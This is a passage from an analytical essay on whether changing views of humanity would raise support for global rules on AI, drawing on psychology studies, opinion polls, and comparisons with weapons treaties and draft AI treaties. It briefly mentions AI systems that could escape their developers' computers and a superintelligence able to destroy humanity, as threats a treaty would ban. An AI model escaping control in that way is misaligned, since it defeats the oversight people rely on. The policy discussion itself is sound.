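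In another experiment, some of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do. Their priorities didn't change either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without training.

The city exercise changed a belief that should have affected people's priorities, but their priorities did not change. This casts some doubt on the expectation that a new view of humanity would produce support for strict rules. A deeper change of worldview might have more effect than a short exercise, but nobody can assume that it would.

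People also tend to judge a danger by how easily they remember an example of it. Schubert and colleagues cite the argument that this habit leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and very large disasters, which are rare. The habit is especially misleading about human extinction, because nobody could ever remember one. But governments can still agree to act without a past example, as they did in 1899 when they banned gas shells before any army had used them.

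### Whether these biases reach negotiators

The people in these studies were mostly shoppers, students and paid online participants. But treaty negotiators have staff, written analyses and months to think. They also count things that don't depend on feeling, such as missiles and inspections. The American officials who reviewed germ weapons in 1969 judged them mainly by their practical usefulness, so a photograph of a victim would probably have changed their assessment little.

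Politicians make such errors too, though. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave similar decision problems to politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as the citizens to several common biases, including sticking with a failing policy because they had already invested in it. But the experiments did not test numbness to mass death, and diplomats negotiating a treaty may decide differently from legislators answering a questionnaire.

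Numbness could also affect treaties through voters, who influence budgets and the legislators who ratify agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has only four permanent officials, but a survey by Coleman and colleagues gives little reason to blame voters for this. The Americans they questioned wanted the world to spend a median of 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, several times what it spends on its armed forces. Respondents did not, however, have to pay anything to give that answer.

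The recorded disputes point to other obstacles, such as the Soviet Union's refusal to open its mines and factories under the Baruch Plan and American doubts that laboratory inspections would catch cheats. Negotiators would have faced both problems even if they had felt every possible death as keenly as the first. Numbness better explains why governments give a danger little attention than why talks fail once they have begun.

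### Measuring human exceptionalism

In *Human Exceptionalist Thinking about Climate Change*, Betz and Coley (2022) asked 54 American undergraduates to rate how likely various living things were to suffer from climate change. The list included humans, polar bears, salmon, coral and magnolia trees. The students rated humans as much less likely to face extinction than any other group.

Twelve environmental scientists thought humans were in less danger than other mammals, reptiles and invertebrates, but in about the same danger as birds, fish and plants. So the students' mistake was to set humans apart from all of these groups rather than only some.

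This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring assumed safety. It is consistent with the estimates that Coleman and colleagues collected, because a person can think humans are more likely than coral to survive and still see a 5 per cent chance that humans won't.

In a second study, Betz and Coley questioned 101 students shortly after two hurricanes struck the United States. Students who agreed more strongly that humans are separate from other species were less likely to blame climate change for the damage and felt less close to the victims. They also reported weaker environmental attitudes and fewer environmentally friendly habits. However, a less direct measure, based on how differently students rated humans and other species, was not linked to either the attitudes or the habits.

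Betz and Coley suggest that human exceptionalism makes people less likely to connect disasters with climate change, which in turn weakens their concern for the environment. They measured everything in a single session, so the influence could also run the other way. Students who already cared little about the environment may have found it easier to agree that humans stand apart.

One part of the study was a true experiment, in which about half of the students drew a diagram of the causes and effects of climate change before answering the questions and the rest drew it afterwards. Drawing it first reduced exceptionalist thinking. This suggests that the belief can change within an hour, but it doesn't show that the change lasts.

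Kim, Betz, Helmuth and Coley (2023) reached similar conclusions from several studies of students and online volunteers, according to Northeastern University's *Human exceptionalism hinders environmental action, Northeastern scientists conclude*. People who believed more strongly in human exceptionalism were less inclined to support measures against climate change or to invest in cleaning up the environment. But the belief can also make people feel guilty and obliged to act, since those who see humans as uniquely powerful may also hold them uniquely responsible.

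### A belief that people learn

Kim and colleagues think exceptionalism is strongest in rich, educated, Western societies, and Kim says some research suggests that people learn it from their culture. Pizza and Kelemen cite suggestive evidence from studies of the Menominee, an Indigenous people of the United States, whose rural members tend to talk about humans as part of nature. Menominee people, landscapers and fishermen are also more likely than city dwellers to group living things by how they depend on one another, for example as predator and prey.

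In Pizza and Kelemen's tests, urban American adults and children aged six and seven usually did not count humans as part of nature. They were more likely to include humans if they thought of the Earth as alive or as having a mind, or if the researchers had encouraged them to think that way. Adults who spent more time in nature, or who read about it or watched programmes on it, also showed more moral concern for the environment.

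If people learn the belief, a society could in principle unlearn it. That helps the exceptionalism claim, because a condition nobody could meet would be useless as advice. But the evidence on the Menominee comes largely from how people talk and reason about plants and animals, so it is little help in predicting whether they would accept foreign inspectors.

Most of this research also relies on correlations in small American samples, and it is about nature. Protecting the environment requires sacrifices partly for other species, so people with a low opinion of those species have an obvious reason to refuse. But the victims of a nuclear war or an engineered plague would be people, so someone who thinks only humans matter might neglect a wetland and still want every nuclear weapon dismantled.

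Confidence in technical repairs is more likely to matter for AI. Brian Helmuth, one of Kim's co-authors, gives the example of people destroying a wetland that absorbed storm water and building a seawall to replace it. The seawall causes more erosion, which then needs repair. People who expect engineering to repair any damage might also expect it to fix whatever goes wrong with AI. That is a reasonable guess, but these researchers did not test it.

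### What news of AI does to the belief

The research on nature also leaves out the belief that human intelligence is unmatched. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) came closer to studying that belief. It found that people rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human after learning about advances in AI. For instance, someone who had prized calculation might put more weight on humour or conscience once machines could calculate better.

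This resembles the defensive reaction that Freud's followers would predict, but it could also be sensible, since a feature no longer distinguishes two things once both turn out to have it. The result also suggests that people can admit that machines have caught up in one ability and still believe that humans are special, so better AI may never produce the change of worldview that some writers are waiting for.

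In *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, Hedrih (2026) reports on a June 2023 survey by Guingrich and Graziano, in which most of the 402 American participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". AI was far less capable then, and some participants had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. The answers may have reflected pride in human intelligence or simply what participants had seen AI do.

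### Religion and hostility to AI

Many religious people believe that God created humans in his image, which is a strong form of human exceptionalism. If that belief makes them hostile to AI, exceptionalism might strengthen support for restraining it. *God or the Machine?* (2026) describes two relevant surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, people who were more religious were also more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, those with stronger religious commitment were more likely to see AI as a threat.

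The researchers tested three possible explanations in the American survey: how progressive people's moral views were, whether they believed humans were created in God's image, and how much they disliked "playing God". They concluded that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may shape the link. Their conclusion does not include belief in creation in God's image, so the study is weak evidence that exceptionalism explains the hostility.

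An aversion to playing God is more like a belief in human limits than human exceptionalism, because it implies that some powers do not belong to people. If this aversion explains much of religious people's hostility to AI, their wariness comes from a kind of humility, which is closer to what critics of exceptionalism would expect. A person can also hold both beliefs, as Pope Leo XIV does in thinking that humans have a unique dignity but should not build everything they can.

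Other research makes it harder to treat religious belief as a source of caution. In eight experiments by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright, thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. The recommendations concerned films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners. Cutright started from the idea that people often see both religion and AI as "diminishing the role of humans". If she is right, a humbler view of humanity could make people trust machines more, which might weaken their support for strict rules.

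*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) argues that religious people may be both wary of AI and open to it, and points to the popularity of religious chatbots. These attitudes are compatible, since a believer might ask a chatbot to explain a passage of scripture and still want governments to ban autonomous weapons. We cannot infer from someone's anxiety about AI, or from their willingness to take its advice, whether they would support a treaty.

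### An experiment on the exceptionalism claim

None of these studies changed what people believed about humanity and then measured their support for rules on weapons or AI. An experiment could do this in four steps:

1. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. One argues that humans are as exposed to extinction as other species, one that machines can surpass human intelligence, and one that a human life is worth no more than an animal's. A control group reads about something unrelated.
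2. They answer questions that show whether the passage changed the belief it was meant to change and left the other two alone.
3. They read about a treaty that would let foreign inspectors into their own country's AI laboratories and slow its economic growth. Half learn that inspectors would probably catch a cheat, and half that a rival could probably hide one. All then say whether they support the treaty.
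4. A month later they answer again and decide whether to give part of their payment to a group campaigning for the treaty.

Researchers could run the same test with treaties on nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but they would need many more people than the studies of exceptionalism had. If half the control group supported the treaty, they would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is more than 6,200 people in each country, and they would want to run the test in at least the United States and China.

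The exceptionalism claim would be stronger if the passages raised approval substantially even when cheating was easy to hide. If the passages raised approval by two points and reliable inspectors raised it by twenty, campaigners would do better to talk about inspectors. If the passage about safety raised approval but the one about human worth lowered it, campaigners would have good reason to warn people about extinction without telling them that humans matter less.

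A smaller version of the experiment with diplomats and legislators would be more informative about treaties, but harder to arrange. The public version could still test whether people have to change their beliefs before they support strict rules. The researchers would only need to count how many members of the control group firmly believed that humans are exceptional but supported the treaty anyway.

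## National loyalty, cultural difference and support for global rules

A voter may judge the danger of AI accurately and still oppose a treaty out of loyalty to their own country, or because they think foreigners wrote it to suit themselves. Better information might not change their mind, but a stronger common human identity might. Common human identity is a person's sense of belonging to humanity as a whole, alongside or above their nation. It differs from human exceptionalism, which concerns how humans rank against other species.

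### Paying into a world fund

Buchan, Brewer and colleagues (2011), in *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, tested whether people with a stronger common human identity cooperate more with foreigners. They ran an experiment in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran, with about 200 adults in each country. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, in *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, explain the rules. Each participant had ten tokens, worth the local equivalent of 50 US cents each, to divide among three pots:

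- Participants kept whatever they put in the personal pot.
- The researchers doubled the local pot and shared it among four people from the same area.
- They tripled the world pot and shared it among those four people and eight others from two foreign countries, which they did not name.

Each token given to the world pot became three, but only a quarter of a token went back to the giver. If everybody gave everything to the world pot, each person would end up with 30 tokens, compared with 20 if everybody gave locally and 10 if nobody gave. But each person earned most by keeping their own tokens, whatever the others did, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma with twelve players.

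People who felt closer to "the world as a whole" gave more to the world pot. In *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) estimate that people with the strongest world identity gave 1.77 tokens more than those with the weakest, after allowing for local and national identity, age, income and other characteristics. Taking all of that from the personal pot would cost the giver about 66 cents. The link between world identity and giving was statistically significant in every country except Russia.

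People with a strong world identity also gave more in the local and national versions of the game, so they were not neglecting their neighbours. Those with a strong national identity gave somewhat less overall, once the researchers allowed for local and world identity. But people who were more attached to their country also tended to be more attached to the world, so patriotism need not prevent someone from caring about foreigners.

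The psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues developed a similar measure called identification with all humanity. They asked Americans how much they identified with people in their community, with other Americans and with "all humans everywhere". Most felt less close to humanity than to their community or country, as participants did in the six-country experiment. People who score higher on the scale are more willing to give to charity, especially for humanitarian work abroad, and some studies have confirmed this with real donations.

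All of this evidence is correlational. Generous people may simply find it easier to say they feel close to everyone. Giving up 66 cents is also much easier than admitting foreign inspectors, and the tokens in the experiment could not be used as weapons.

Expectations about what others would give accounted for about 40 per cent of the link between world identity and gifts to the world pot. People with a strong world identity expected others to give more, and they overestimated the world group's gifts by more than other participants did. In a trust dilemma, such optimism could help both sides hold back. But an optimist will be slower to notice if the other side is secretly cheating, so inspection is still needed even where people share a common human identity.

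Cooperation may also create a shared identity. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2025) describes an online experiment in which groups of six, each split into two local teams of three, played 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep a coin or invest it. Players invested in the whole group 68 per cent of the time when that was the only investment available, but 45 per cent of the time when they could also invest in their local team. The share rose back to 61 per cent when the researchers raised the reward for success by the whole group from 2 coins to 2.5.

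The larger reward thus restored about two-thirds of the lost cooperation, without any attempt to make players feel more united. Pilgrim and colleagues also measured how close players felt to each group as the game went on, and concluded that identity and cooperation influenced each other. If the same is true of countries, a treaty that works could strengthen people's common human identity, so governments would not have to wait for it to develop first.

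### Robots as outsiders

Advanced machines might also make people more aware of what they have in common. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies of this idea, with 3,312 participants. Those who thought about robot workers expressed less prejudice towards people of other races and religions, and were more willing to accept them as leaders or relatives. In an economic simulation, they also divided wages more equally between their own group and others. The last two studies suggested that this happened because robots made people see all humans as one group.

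If so, a stronger sense of being human could help cooperation, because contrasting people with machines puts foreigners and compatriots in the same group. President Reagan similarly imagined an alien threat uniting humanity. Li and Wu want people to treat AI as an equal subject, but doing so might weaken the contrast that brings people together.

Other research on automation found the opposite effect. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), Gamez-Djokic and Waytz combined 12 studies with more than 31,000 participants and found that people who worried more about automation had more negative views of immigrants. In one experiment, automation made people more likely to discriminate against immigrants when choosing whom to lay off.

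The two findings are compatible. People may unite when they think of robots as a strange new group, and become more hostile to each other when they think robots will leave fewer jobs. AI could have both effects. Unlike Reagan's aliens, AI systems also belong to somebody, so an American who fears a Chinese system may think of it as Chinese before thinking of it as inhuman.

Telling people about their common humanity does not seem to be enough to change their views. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes a survey experiment in which some Americans read a message in favour of keeping ahead of China, others read about the risks of an arms race, and others read an appeal to common humanity. Only the message about risks had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. Reading a short text is a weak test of how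 a worldview affects people's opinions, but the message about risks was equally short and still had an effect.

### Different fears, similar demands

Cultures differ in what they fear about AI. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 500 people in each country about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People were more afraid when they thought a job required qualities that AI could not have. Someone who thinks a judge needs compassion may therefore fear an AI judge more than someone who thinks a judge mainly needs consistency. Dong and colleagues could predict differences between countries from what people there expected of each job and of AI.

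These differences would make it hard to write global rules for AI in courts and churches. They matter much less for a treaty against systems that escape human control, because countries can sign it without agreeing on whether robots should serve as priests.

Differences in general optimism about AI could be a bigger obstacle. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with under 45 per cent of Americans, but optimism may be hard to tell from fear in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. In Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of 1,028 students at two leading Chinese universities in April 2024, 35 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 per cent opposed it. Around 60 per cent of Americans had supported such a pause in an earlier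 poll. But the Chinese sample was a small elite, and AI has advanced enormously since the students were surveyed.

Optimists can still want strict rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents said whether AI needs regulation and made nine choices, each between two proposed regulations. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

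| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.3 | Safety | International |
| China | 5.6 | No clear preference | National |
| Germany | 5.3 | Safety | International |
| India | 4.8 | Safety, by a modest margin | International |
| South Africa | 5.1 | Safety | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | Safety | International |
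| United States | 5.4 | Safety | No clear preference |

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They chose international proposals only about three points more often than national ones, though the gap was larger for military AI. So people in most of these countries slightly prefer international rules, but people in the two countries whose agreement matters most do not.

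Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Americans and Chinese are less keen on international rules because their countries lead in AI. Beijing accepts international oversight within a UN framework, so the Chinese respondents were not simply repeating official policy. Some of them may have suspected that "international" rules would mean Western ones, but the researchers did not ask about this.

### What Americans think about falling behind

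American opinion on AI regulation depends heavily on whether a question mentions other countries. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a Politico poll the same month, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind would be acceptable.

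How important Americans say it is to lead in AI also depends on how the question is worded. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent rated its importance at least 6 out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43 per cent called it extremely or very important, with Republicans at 54 per cent and Democrats at 34 per cent. Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

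People can want their country to lead in a technology and still want it to cooperate with others. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that 60 per cent thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. But respondents also put international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide whether and how to develop it. The institute campaigns for strict rules, so its polls deserve some caution. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports a separate survey in which most Americans favoured more cooperation with China on diplomatic issues.

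An American who would accept a slowdown only if China slowed down too is in the same position as a state in a trust dilemma. Such a person might support an agreement that bound both countries and let each check the other's compliance. These pollsters asked about slowing down, leading and cooperating, but not about an agreement of that kind.

People in different countries seem to disagree less about safety than their governments do. Lundgren and Tallberg consider American policy, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, the least consistent with what people want, including Americans. The American public is undecided on international rules, while President Trump rejects a global scheme outright. Public opinion is therefore not a firm barrier to an agreement, but it may not be enough to produce one, just as American support for a world government in 1946 did not lead to one.

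### Planetary ideas in national politics

Blake and Gilman hope that people who understand their place in the planet's systems will want planetary institutions. In their Noema essay *The New Planetary Nationalism*, Shoshitaishvili and Sideris point out that nationalists can use the same understanding. In 2019 the French far-right politician Jordan Bardella called borders "the environment's greatest ally". In a 2020 plan, the Russian government noted that a warmer climate could open more of the country to farming. Bardella and the Russian government both took a planetary change seriously and looked for a national advantage in it.

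The same idea can appeal to people with opposing politics. Gorbachev said the idea of the "noosphere", a layer of human thought and technology surrounding the Earth, helped inspire his new thinking. Steve Bannon, the American nationalist, has also said it attracts him.

Shoshitaishvili and Sideris are particularly concerned about technology leaders. Elon Musk wants humanity to settle Mars but has supported a political movement that opposes international arrangements such as the Paris climate agreement. Other Silicon Valley figures say the United States must beat China in AI, although the technology will affect everyone. Shoshitaishvili and Sideris think some of these leaders support nationalists because doing so gives them more political influence and fewer constraints on their projects than they would have under a global regulator.

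If that is right, these leaders use nationalism partly to protect a business, and changing how they see humanity would not remove that motive. But the essay infers motives mostly from alliances and public statements, and accepts that some leaders may be sincere nationalists.

Turobov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that describing AI development as a race between two countries obscures a good deal of cooperation. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They found that the bodies had similar goals, such as holding people accountable for what algorithms do, protecting data and preparing workers for change, although they had expected to find the world splitting into camps.

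Governments and regional bodies have often pursued the same goal by different methods. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and ASEAN, for example, both want AI decisions to be open to challenge. APEC relies on human officials with final authority, while ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov thinks governments should accept each other's methods if they give equivalent protection, instead of demanding identical rules. American and Chinese researchers have cooperated too, meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for the most advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

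This is good evidence that governments share some aims, but few of those aims require a state to give up an advantage over a rival. Policy documents also show what governments agree on, not whether they comply. Equivalent methods may be enough to handle complaints about an algorithm, but two rivals limiting dangerous AI would need to measure the same thing in the same way, as Russia and the United States did when counting warheads.

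### Rules written by a few

Poorer states have a different complaint, that a few powerful countries write the rules for everyone else. In 2022 the African Union called for Africans to develop their own ethics, policies and systems of accountability for AI. By 2024 it wanted global governance to "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". Turobov describes this as a demand to help draft the rules, not just comment on a finished text. These states also have reason to worry about who will gain from AI. Pew Research Center found that even in the United States, 51 per cent of adults expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and only 7 per cent expect it to narrow.

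Defenders of the weapons treaties can reply that nearly every country still joined, even when the rules were unequal or drafted by foreigners, partly because members got something in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can trade more freely in chemicals and ask for help if attacked with chemical weapons. The ozone agreement gives clearer evidence that benefits matter, because China and India joined only after richer countries agreed to help pay for substitutes for the banned gases.

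But benefits do not give a country any say over the rules, and powerful states may not deliver what they promise. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up the option of letting it expire and extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers promised further steps towards disarmament, including a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999, and it has still not come into force.

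An AI agreement could offer poorer countries medical systems, computing power or training. Sharing the technology itself would be riskier. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Richer countries could reduce that risk by letting others use AI systems over the internet without handing over the models. But the richer countries could then cut off access at any time, so poorer countries would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access and a vote on the rules.

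## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions, and where diplomacy stands

Promises of access and a vote might bring poorer countries into an AI treaty, but the treaty would achieve little unless the countries that build the most advanced systems also joined and complied. The weapons agreements worked best when states had limited use for the weapon, outsiders could see whether members complied, and members gained something by joining. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

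### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Writers on AI governance often look to nuclear history for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do much of the research on AI, software is hard for outsiders to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

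Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful. It provides words for describing a rivalry and examples of failed approaches to avoid. It also makes radical plans easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. She adds that we can also learn from nuclear policies that would not work for AI.

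That last point makes the comparison very hard to challenge, because similarities and differences both count in its favour. Hatz also chose works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is unsurprising that they contain some. Comparing AI with all three kinds of weapon, one condition at a time, is more useful.

### How much states want it

States have more reasons to want advanced AI than they had to want nuclear weapons. Armed forces can use it to find targets, fly drones and break into enemy networks, and companies can use it in almost every industry. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. A country that gave up AI altogether would also lose its civilian benefits, whereas a country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep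 its nuclear power stations.

A narrower ban would require giving up less. Governments could stop only the largest training runs, the computations that produce new models, and let people keep using existing models. But companies compete largely by training better models, so even this ban would take away much of what they want. AI is closest to the nuclear case in military value, and its commercial value makes restraint even harder.

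The comparison would change if governments stopped believing they could control the AI they built. American officials gave up germ weapons in 1969 partly because nobody could be sure of confining the disease. An uncontrollable superintelligence would likewise endanger the government that built it, so governments would have much less reason to want one. But they would still want every weaker system they thought they could control, and nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

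### How many could build it

Only a handful of companies, almost all American or Chinese, can train the most advanced models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. On this condition, AI is even easier to govern than nuclear weapons, which nine countries have.

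Many more people can use a trained model than can train one. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough chips can then run the model or train it further. This is closer to the case of chemical weapons, which most countries with a chemical industry could make.

Secrecy may not keep the number of builders small for long. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies stole the secrets of the American bomb project despite its tight security. Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate, even from laboratories as closely guarded as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind.

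### What inspectors could count

Training advanced AI, much like making nuclear weapons, takes physical equipment that outsiders can detect and count. A company needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, and the data centers that house them can draw as much electricity as a city. Satellites can spot these buildings, their cooling equipment and their power lines. Inspectors could also track chips much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for uranium, by comparing the number that factories made with the number that owners declare.

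But an inspector can't tell what a chip is doing by looking at it. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Checking how people use chips is therefore more like the chemical case, where a factory that makes pesticides could also make nerve agents. Inspectors would need some record of the computations, which might reveal a company's methods. This is again Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspectors who see too much.

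Small groups of chips are harder to find. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type that companies bought in huge numbers from 2023, together use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric kettles.

### What they could not see

A stocktake would reveal the theft of ten kilograms of plutonium but not the copying of an AI model, because copying leaves the original in place. Even a very large model fits on a few portable drives.

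Better algorithms are even harder to inspect, because they may exist only in a few people's heads. They also weaken any limit on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original value within two years to stay equally strict.

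Here AI is closest to the biological case. A state can also hide a germ weapons programme in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and what such a programme needs most is knowledge. Outsiders might have to rely on defectors to learn of a secret AI project, as with the Soviet and Iraqi germ weapons programmes. Employees of leading AI companies have publicly called for tools to slow development, which suggests that some might report such a project. An employee in China might take a much greater risk by doing so.

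### What would happen to a cheat

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) examines the common proposal for an AI inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He thinks it could do valuable technical work but warns that it could not make states obey. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build dangerous AI, could veto any penalty against themselves if the inspectorate, like the IAEA, had to leave penalties to the UN Security Council.

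Each would therefore have to rely on its own response to the other's cheating, as the United States and Russia did under their missile treaties. Those treaties are the closest nuclear precedent for penalties in an AI agreement. But if the United States had found a secret Russian missile, it would still have had time to build more of its own. A response to cheating on AI might come too late if a short lead could become permanent.

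Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", to deter cheating by threatening sabotage. Each state would know that its rival could attack its data centres if it tried to get superintelligence alone, so neither would try. To carry out the threat, a state would have to know where its rival's data centres were and recognise a forbidden project in time. Sabotage might also start a war, and it could leave outsiders knowing less than before, as the strikes on Iran did.

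Wasil also observes that states comply with agreements unevenly as governments and alliances change. He thinks this matters less for AI, because an agreement need not be permanent. It could give an international laboratory time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, which he suggests might take 10, 30 or 50 years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty 31, so 10 or 30 years is realistic.

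### What members would gain

The weapons treaties rewarded members with nuclear technology and freer trade in chemicals, and an AI treaty could offer chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", another proposal that Hatz reviews, would have countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together withhold chips from those that refused to join. This closely resembles the nuclear bargain and is open to the same complaint, that a club of rich countries makes the rules.

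Chips would be a weaker reward for China than they once were. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, and if he is right, better American chips would still be useful to them. But the United States would have to offer chips that it now withholds for its own security.

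Sharing safety methods also has problems. Hatz cites research by Ding on American efforts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China keep nuclear weapons safe. Ding found that the more complex the technology was, the more trust the two sides needed, since each might expose secrets by explaining it. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, investing in safety can increase the danger, because developers who feel safer release immature systems sooner.

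### A treaty that counts chips

The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared online with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much computing that would take, the draft limits computing well below the level its drafters fear. It measures each training run by the number of arithmetical operations:

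- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run in advance, hand over the code and let officials examine the data. A new International Superintelligence Agency has 30 days to object, can take longer if it gives notice, and can order a pause.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal unless two-thirds of the agency's council agree to an exception, for example for medical technology.
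- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The draft's limit is a twentieth of that, so it would stop companies from training even a model as large as GPT-4 from scratch.

Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone who secretly linked ten such groups could reach that total in 73 days. Chips seldom run at full speed, so both times are minimums.

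The limit on further training is easier to break. A single group of 16 chips, which the draft allows people to keep outside monitored sites, could reach 10²³ operations in 73 days. The draft counts all training of models that existed before the treaty as further training. A violator with a stolen copy of a powerful model would therefore need far less equipment than one starting from scratch, and inspectors would be much less likely to find that equipment.

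The agency would have a 15-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council. They would have no veto, and most decisions would need only a majority. The agency's director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would need the council's approval to last beyond 30 days. These procedures would help the rules keep up with the technology much better than the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule does. But the United States has relied on its Security Council veto since 1945 and China since 1971, and both would be giving up that protection on a technology they value highly.

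Inspections of suspicious sites would need approval from a majority of the council, so they would be harder to start than challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no member has ever requested. But an accuser would at least know that most of the council supported it.

Under the draft, only members could own powerful AI chips. Its notes compare a non-member building a superintelligence to a large nuclear war. If governments agreed with that comparison, they might use force against countries that had never signed the treaty. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and their figures are guesses, so these details matter less than the general design. The draft's main strength is that it limits things people can count, but SALT also did this, and both superpowers got round it.

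### A ban on dangerous abilities, and a route through the courts

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House doubt that the United States and China will accept binding rules without a crisis, so they would probably expect his appeal to fail.

Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that set out a mechanism for such a ban in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. The plan would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. It would also ban some of the steps towards it, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can break out of their developers' computers. A ban of this kind does not go out of date when somebody finds a more efficient algorithm, just as the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion covers poisons nobody has discovered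 yet.

It is also harder to check. Inspectors would have to test what a model can do, and a developer could show them a weaker one. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so governments would have to decide how much of this work counts as AI improving AI. A sensible treaty might combine the two methods, using limits on chips to find the projects worth testing.

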